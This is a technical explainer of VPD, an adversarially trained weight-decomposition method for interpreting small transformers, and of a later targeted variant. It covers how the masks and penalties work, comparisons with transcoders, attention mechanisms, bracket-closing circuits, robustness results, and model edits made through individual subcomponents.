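Random strengths rarely produce the worst case. Suppose 100 subcomponents have importance 0 on some token, but at full strength 50 of them each raise a certain logit by 0.1 and the other 50 each lower it by 0.1. With random strengths, these effects mostly cancel and the logit typically changes by about 0.3. Keeping the 50 that raise it and removing the 50 that lower it raises the logit by 5, which multiplies the odds of the corresponding output token by almost 150.

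VPD searches for such combinations. The formula for the masks is the same, but where SPD draws the number r_c for each subcomponent at random, VPD lets an adversary choose it:

1. Run the model with the current masks and measure the KL divergence between its output probabilities and the original model's.
2. Use the gradient to move every r_c in the direction that increases the divergence, keeping it between 0 and 1.
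3. Repeat a few times, then train the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the divergence under the resulting masks.

During training, the adversary takes only three steps on each batch of text and carries its choices over to the next batch, which saves computation. VPD also keeps SPD's random masks, mainly because they stop training from stalling early on.

A leftover component holds any difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. The method fixes this component's importance at 0 and penalises its size, and the adversary can vary its strength too.

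The adversary is especially important because the network that predicts the importances is so large. It is a transformer that receives the activations from every matrix and every token, including later tokens in the text. Based on the dimensions in the paper, it has roughly 540 million weights, about 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to decompose. A network like this could work out the next token itself and select whichever subcomponents happen to produce it. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that they could trivially get a near-perfect score by training the system with the importances themselves as masks. Such a score would be little evidence of how the original model works.

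### A penalty on frequent use

VPD also discourages subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. If two rank-one mechanisms write in the same direction, their sum is still a rank-one matrix, so one subcomponent can hold both. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one thing when the value it read was positive and another when it was negative.

The ordinary penalty on importance does not prevent such mergers. Suppose that four tokens in a batch need mechanism A and four others need mechanism B. A merged subcomponent is important on eight tokens and two separate ones are important on four each, so the total is 8 either way. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses:

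frequency penalty ∝ Σ_c n_c · log₂(1 + n_c)

Here n_c is roughly the number of tokens in the batch that need subcomponent c. The penalty is 8 · log₂ 9 = 25.4 for the merged subcomponent and 2 · 4 · log₂ 5 = 18.6 for the separate ones, so training now favours the split.

The researchers arrived at this formula mostly by trial and error, but they also give a reason for it. An error in a subcomponent does damage every time the model uses that subcomponent, so frequently used ones need more bits to describe accurately enough. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

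### The lookup-table argument

A decomposition can reproduce every output of a network without explaining how the network computes them. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. Each input in the training data has its own component, which gives the right output for that input when used alone as the network's weights. The component's importance is 1 on that input and 0 on every other. One more component, with importance 0 on every input, makes the sum of all the components equal the original weights.

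The components of this decomposition add up correctly, and each input needs only one of them, but the decomposition just memorises the training data and would not work on new inputs. Someone could build it without looking inside the network.

A lookup table, with one component for each input, fails when combinations of its supposedly unimportant components are tested. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2 could be split into three components equal to 2, one for each of three inputs, and a leftover of −4. On the first input, the first component alone gives the right output, and the second supposedly does not matter. But turning on the second as well makes the network multiply by 4.

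The same requirement allows researchers to combine explanations. Let S₁ be the components needed on input x₁ and S₂ those needed on x₂. Any component that is only in S₂ is unimportant on x₁, so including it should make no difference there. If f(x | S) is the output on x when the network has only the components in S, then

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

A researcher could then explain how the model handles one prompt at a time, merge those explanations into an account of one skill, and merge the accounts of several skills into an account of a broader one. The circuits for string operations could not be merged this way. When Mondorf and colleagues joined the repeat circuit to the swap circuit, the combined circuit could no longer repeat a string.

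### What 9,972 subcomponents preserve

The researchers started VPD with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were still live, meaning that their average importance was above one millionth. Each token needs 205 of them on average, or 2.1%. The live subcomponents are spread unevenly across layers, with 3,709 in layer 0 and only 848 in layer 1.

To measure how much of the model these subcomponents preserve, the researchers used its loss, the average negative log-probability it assigns to the actual next token. They also worked out how far through its original training the model had reached the same loss, which they call the compute recovered. All the masked versions in this table omit the leftover component:

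| Version of the model | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

At a loss of 2.94, the typical probability of the right token is about 21% lower than in the original model. The original model had reached this loss after only 12% of its training. Models learn the most early in training, so a small increase in loss can greatly reduce the compute recovered. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one other figure to compare, from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They caution that the measure may not be comparable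 between models.

The table also shows that the supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter collectively, since turning them on lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.72. The 205 subcomponents are therefore a simplified account of what the model does on a token.

Most subcomponents seem to respond to recognisable kinds of text. To test this, the researchers showed a language model several examples on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. After they discarded importances below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder features trained in the usual way.

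### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This was true whether they counted the parts per matrix, the parts per MLP layer or the total number of weights involved.

But the comparison favours VPD, because VPD learns to match the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to match each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. The best of these transcoders did better than VPD as long as the test matched their training.

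There are two ways to run several transcoders together. Each can receive the original model's activations, or it can receive activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD, so lower is better:

| | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | about 2.9–3.5 |
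| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | about 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A transcoder that had learned what its MLP layer does should do about equally well in both tests. These transcoders seem to have learned to correct for one another's errors. Transcoders trained one layer at a time did better when tested together, with an increase of about 0.56 to 0.99, but still did worse than VPD. VPD is more stable because its masked matrices run inside the original architecture, with the same nonlinearities, and because training exposes them to many patterns of removal.

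VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents. All four versions used between 6,500 and 7,000, counting only subcomponents that activate at least once per million tokens, which is why the count is lower than 9,972. By contrast, the number of live transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. Random and adversarial masks explain the difference. If VPD split one mechanism into many narrow copies, the masks would turn on several at once and make the output too large.

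A second test is less convincing. As a sign of splitting, the researchers looked for subcomponents whose writing direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with more than one subcomponent in a larger decomposition. This was true of 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents and 57% of the features in a small transcoder. However, VPD's subcomponents vary so much between runs that many have no match at all. When the researchers changed only the random seed, a subcomponent's writing direction had an average similarity of 0.48 with its closest match.

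The average was 0.52 for reading directions and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. All three averages are well above the values for untrained subcomponents (0.13, 0.13 and 0.01). Transcoders trained on the final output were no more consistent, but those trained in the usual way scored higher, at 0.81 for the per-layer kind and 0.61 for the cross-layer kind. VPD therefore finds a stable number of subcomponents, but not always the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a space of equally good decompositions, much as Chen and colleagues argue for circuits.

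### Attention spread over several heads

VPD can decompose attention layers in the same way as any others, and the results help to explain why a head attends where it does. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku could not show this. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. VPD splits both the query matrix and the key matrix into subcomponents, so the attention score between two tokens is a sum over pairs:

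score = Σ over pairs (c, c′) of (amount c reads now) · (interaction of c and c′ at this distance) · (amount c′ read earlier)

The interaction depends on the distance between the tokens because the model rotates queries and keys according to their positions. Suppose the query subcomponent reads 2 and the key subcomponent reads 3. If their interaction is 0.5 for neighbouring tokens, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If it is −0.1 for tokens ten places apart, the pair subtracts 0.6.

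Many language models have a previous-token head, which attends mostly to the token just before the current one. In this model it is head 1 in layer 1, which gives the previous token about 60% of its attention, though other heads in the layer also attend to that token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, and this pattern appears in several heads.

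Removing query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other had little effect. This is good evidence that several heads carry out one mechanism together. A researcher who ablated heads one at a time would probably describe it as several mechanisms. The heads appear to read mostly different information from the previous token, so using several may let the layer copy more information than one head could, though the evidence for this is weak.

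Subcomponent 316 is also an example of reuse. Together with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, it makes several heads attend to the last boundary in the text. This could help the model close brackets or continue a list. Key subcomponent 119 is important on only 16% of tokens, so the interaction depends on what the earlier text contains.

Other pairs are more specialised. Query subcomponent 308 responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. One key subcomponent responds to "it", and another mostly to "there" and "here". Query subcomponent 308 and the "it" key subcomponent together detect phrases like "it is", but rather crudely, since they often connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. An explanation this detailed can predict the model's mistakes as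 well as its successes.

### Closing a bracket

The researchers also traced whole predictions. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. To find which subcomponents this prediction needs, they kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for this prompt alone, using as few subcomponents as possible. They used a lenient method and a strict one. The lenient method uses the importances directly as masks, so a subcomponent with importance 0 is always off. The strict method also requires the prediction to hold under random and adversarial masks.

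The lenient method kept only 14 subcomponents, while the strict method kept 158. The 14 subcomponents predict ">" correctly and seem to form a simple route. Subcomponents of the attention matrices in layer 2 bring information about "<" to the final token, and the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 turn it into a prediction of ">". But with adversarial masks, these 14 subcomponents fail completely.

The lenient method can miss that a layer matters, as it did with layer 1. When the researchers removed the relevant attention outputs in this layer from the original model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same outputs from the larger graph, the probability fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks, in line with the original model, but stayed at about 1.000 with the importances as masks.

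In the larger graph, layer 1 carries information about "<" forward, using both the previous-token pair and the boundary pair. This helps trigger a query in layer 2 for opening brackets and similar marks, so the two attention layers work partly in sequence. Two MLP subcomponents then single out the angle bracket. Removing the one in layer 2 from the original model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.243, removing the one in layer 3 lowers it to 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then predicts other closing marks instead, such as ")", so it seems to represent that something is open without representing which kind of bracket it is.

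The same thing happened with "The princess lost", which the model continues with "her" 58.6% of the time. Six subcomponents alone raised this to 89.5%, but adversarial masks lowered it to less than 0.05%. The strict method kept 150 subcomponents, which still gave "her" a probability of 44.3% under adversarial masks.

The six subcomponents fail the adversarial test, but they match the most influential routes in the larger graph almost exactly. One route carries the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. They leave out how the model suppresses other continuations, which also explains why the small graph's predictions are more confident than the model's. Bushnaq and colleagues think that most circuits found with learned masks have the same weakness, because the usual methods never test partial or adversarial removal.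 The three-edge chain that solves indirect object identification in GPT-2 small may be an extreme case.

Some subcomponents are also reused across prompts. For "The prince lost", the strict method kept 160 subcomponents, and 95 of them were also in the princess graph at the same position. That is an overlap (IoU) of 95 / (150 + 160 − 95) = 44%. As expected, the subcomponents that carry femaleness are missing from the prince graph. Measuring the overlap between unrelated prompts would show how much of the 44% comes from subcomponents that nearly every prompt needs.

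These graphs are incomplete explanations. The researchers interpreted only the main routes and described the rest in general terms. The arrows come from gradients, which show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on one prompt but not what function connects them.

### How much robustness to demand

The decomposition withstands a weak adversary but not a strong one. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model when the adversary takes more steps. It has to use the same r_c for every token in a batch of 128 texts, so it cannot tailor its choices to a single token:

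| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps, the masked model is therefore far worse than random guessing, although the adversary has changed only the leftover component and subcomponents that are less than fully important.

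Strictly speaking, this violates the guarantee behind the lookup-table argument, since some combinations of unimportant subcomponents ruin the output. But Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, many inactive mechanisms each add a little random noise to the output, which normally cancels out. An adversary that keeps the positive noise and removes the negative noise can change the output drastically, as in the example with 100 subcomponents. A decomposition robust to this would have to count every one of those mechanisms as important, even though the model hardly uses them.

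Requiring the same masks across a whole batch is meant to separate noise from real flaws in the decomposition, because a particular pattern of noise should matter on only a few tokens, while a flaw should matter on many. The researchers don't know where the boundary between the two lies, and they suggest asking which removals someone would actually want to make. For instance, a person who removes subcomponents to erase the model's knowledge of biology is unlikely to accidentally choose the one combination that ruins its French.

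This is a reasonable standard for editing, but it needs a different test. Combining explanations only requires turning on subcomponents that are important on other texts. A long adversarial search covers much stranger combinations, so the failure at 320 steps doesn't rule out combining explanations, though the moderate result at 20 steps doesn't show that it works either. One could test this directly by taking the subcomponents needed for each prompt in many pairs, running the model with both sets, and measuring how much its output changes. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a similar change to training, in which the adversary would focus on sums of subcomponents that other texts in the batch need.

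Another difficulty is that VPD identifies mechanisms by when the model needs them. It can find subcomponents that are important on almost every token, as the previous-token pair shows. But if several mechanisms in one matrix were all important on every token, the penalties would not reward separating them.

### Editing the model through its subcomponents

If subcomponents are real parts of the model, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in the layer 2 MLP that is important on the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They kept its reading direction but replaced its writing direction with one that raises the logit of "o". The edited model completes emoticons as surprised faces.

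For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trained matrix to the original weights. They measured how much each edit changed predictions elsewhere, on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and across the whole dataset. An adapter trained on 10 examples changed these predictions less than the hand edit did near emoticons, but more across the dataset. An adapter trained on 947 examples changed them less than the hand edit on both measures.

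The hand edit is more impressive than this result suggests, because it required no training of its own and was the first technique the researchers tried. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, which supplied their training examples by identifying the tokens where the subcomponent was important. On the other hand, the researchers chose emoticons because the model has a few subcomponents that deal with almost nothing else, and Goodfire's *Paper Summary* acknowledges that fine-tuning performs better.

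A later post from Goodfire, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, makes a stronger case with the same model. Goodfire trained only the strengths of existing subcomponents, aiming to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The first attempt used 16 subcomponents and usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well. Most of the subcomponents' automatically written labels mentioned foreign languages in general, and only one mentioned German alone, which explains the wider damage.

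The researcher then adjusted a single number, the strength of that subcomponent. Reversing its sign reduced German predictions to chance after training on about four German tokens, while adding less than 0.1 to the loss on English. Adapters needed 32 tokens. The edit hardly affected French or Spanish, even though the training was not designed to protect them. It damaged Italian, however, and examining the examples suggested that the subcomponent is not specific to German.

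An adapter restricted to the same matrix still greatly reduced performance in the other languages, so the benefit comes from editing the subcomponent, not just from editing the right matrix. The label helped predict what the edit would do, but imperfectly. As the post notes, the comparison of token counts is somewhat unfair because VPD had already processed plenty of German text during the decomposition.

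### Decomposing only the part of interest

VPD requires a lot of compute. Decomposing this small model took 400,000 training steps on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model itself, and every step also runs the large importance network and the adversary. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, reduces the compute by decomposing only the mechanisms needed for a chosen set of inputs.

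One shortcut is to run an ordinary decomposition on the chosen inputs alone, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* did with two sentences about athletes. Removing one of the resulting subcomponents may then have arbitrary effects on other text, because a few inputs use only some of the directions that a matrix can act on, and the subcomponents can do anything in the other directions without affecting the result on the chosen inputs.

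The targeted method therefore trains on two streams of text and gives each matrix a catch-all component, which is the original matrix minus all its subcomponents:

1. On target text, the adversary can weaken or remove the catch-all, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output by themselves.
2. On other text, the catch-all is always fully on, and the subcomponents help only where the model needs them.
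3. The penalty on importance applies to the subcomponents on both kinds of text but never to the catch-all.

Any mechanism not needed for the target text goes into the catch-all, where it incurs no penalty. The third rule also favours remaining subcomponents that interfere with other text as little as possible.

Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three of the 100 functions that the toy network computes with 50 neurons. The method found exactly three subcomponents in the input matrix and took about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for all 100 functions.

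They then returned to the four-layer model and targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The method found 1,638 subcomponents and took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. On CSS, a model made of only these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language, the divergence was at least 2, and the model often repeated one word, such as "the" in English.

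Many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also important outside CSS, so removing them all would damage other skills. The researchers instead removed some that are rarely active elsewhere, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. This made the model's predictions worse on CSS but did not change them on other languages. A skill in this model therefore seems to combine general subcomponents with some that are surprisingly specific to one context.

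The choice of target text determines how finely the method divides the model. With only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", it found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model. The full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same prompts. The 77 are not just a subset of the 1,708, because the method can merge two mechanisms in one matrix if they always work together on the target text. The results for these two prompts were consistent. When the researchers decomposed the model for each prompt separately, 69 of the 77 had a strong match in at least one of the new decompositions.

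Targeting also let the researchers study a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, about the size of GPT-2 small. Python programmers conventionally abbreviate numpy to "np" and pandas to "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one library erased its abbreviation and changed almost nothing else. When the researchers ran an ordinary decomposition on the two prompts alone, removing any subcomponent had heavy side effects.

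They also selected a numpy subcomponent and a pandas subcomponent in the same matrix and swapped their writing directions, adjusting the lengths to compensate for differences in how strongly each one reads. The model then abbreviated numpy to "pd" and pandas to "np", including in ordinary code, with little effect on most other text. They tried this on only two pairs, one in an attention matrix and one in an MLP matrix, and it worked both times. This is some of the best evidence that subcomponents match the model's own mechanisms, because the decomposition is never trained for such swaps. But short memorised phrases are an easy case, and the evidence is not independent, since Sharkey also worked on VPD and is at Goodfire.

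Redundant mechanisms are already difficult for SPD, and they may be a bigger problem for the targeted method because the catch-all can absorb a duplicate mechanism. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy transformer to copy a number in two separate attention layers, and the decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved in the copying.

To look for missing mechanisms in the language models, they removed each subcomponent from the full model and from the extracted circuit. If the removal harms only the circuit, something in the catch-all or among the inactive subcomponents is probably compensating in the full model. They found no clear sign of this for the numpy and pandas prompts, but some sign of it for the CSS prompts. Someone who removed subcomponents to erase a skill could therefore leave a second copy of it.
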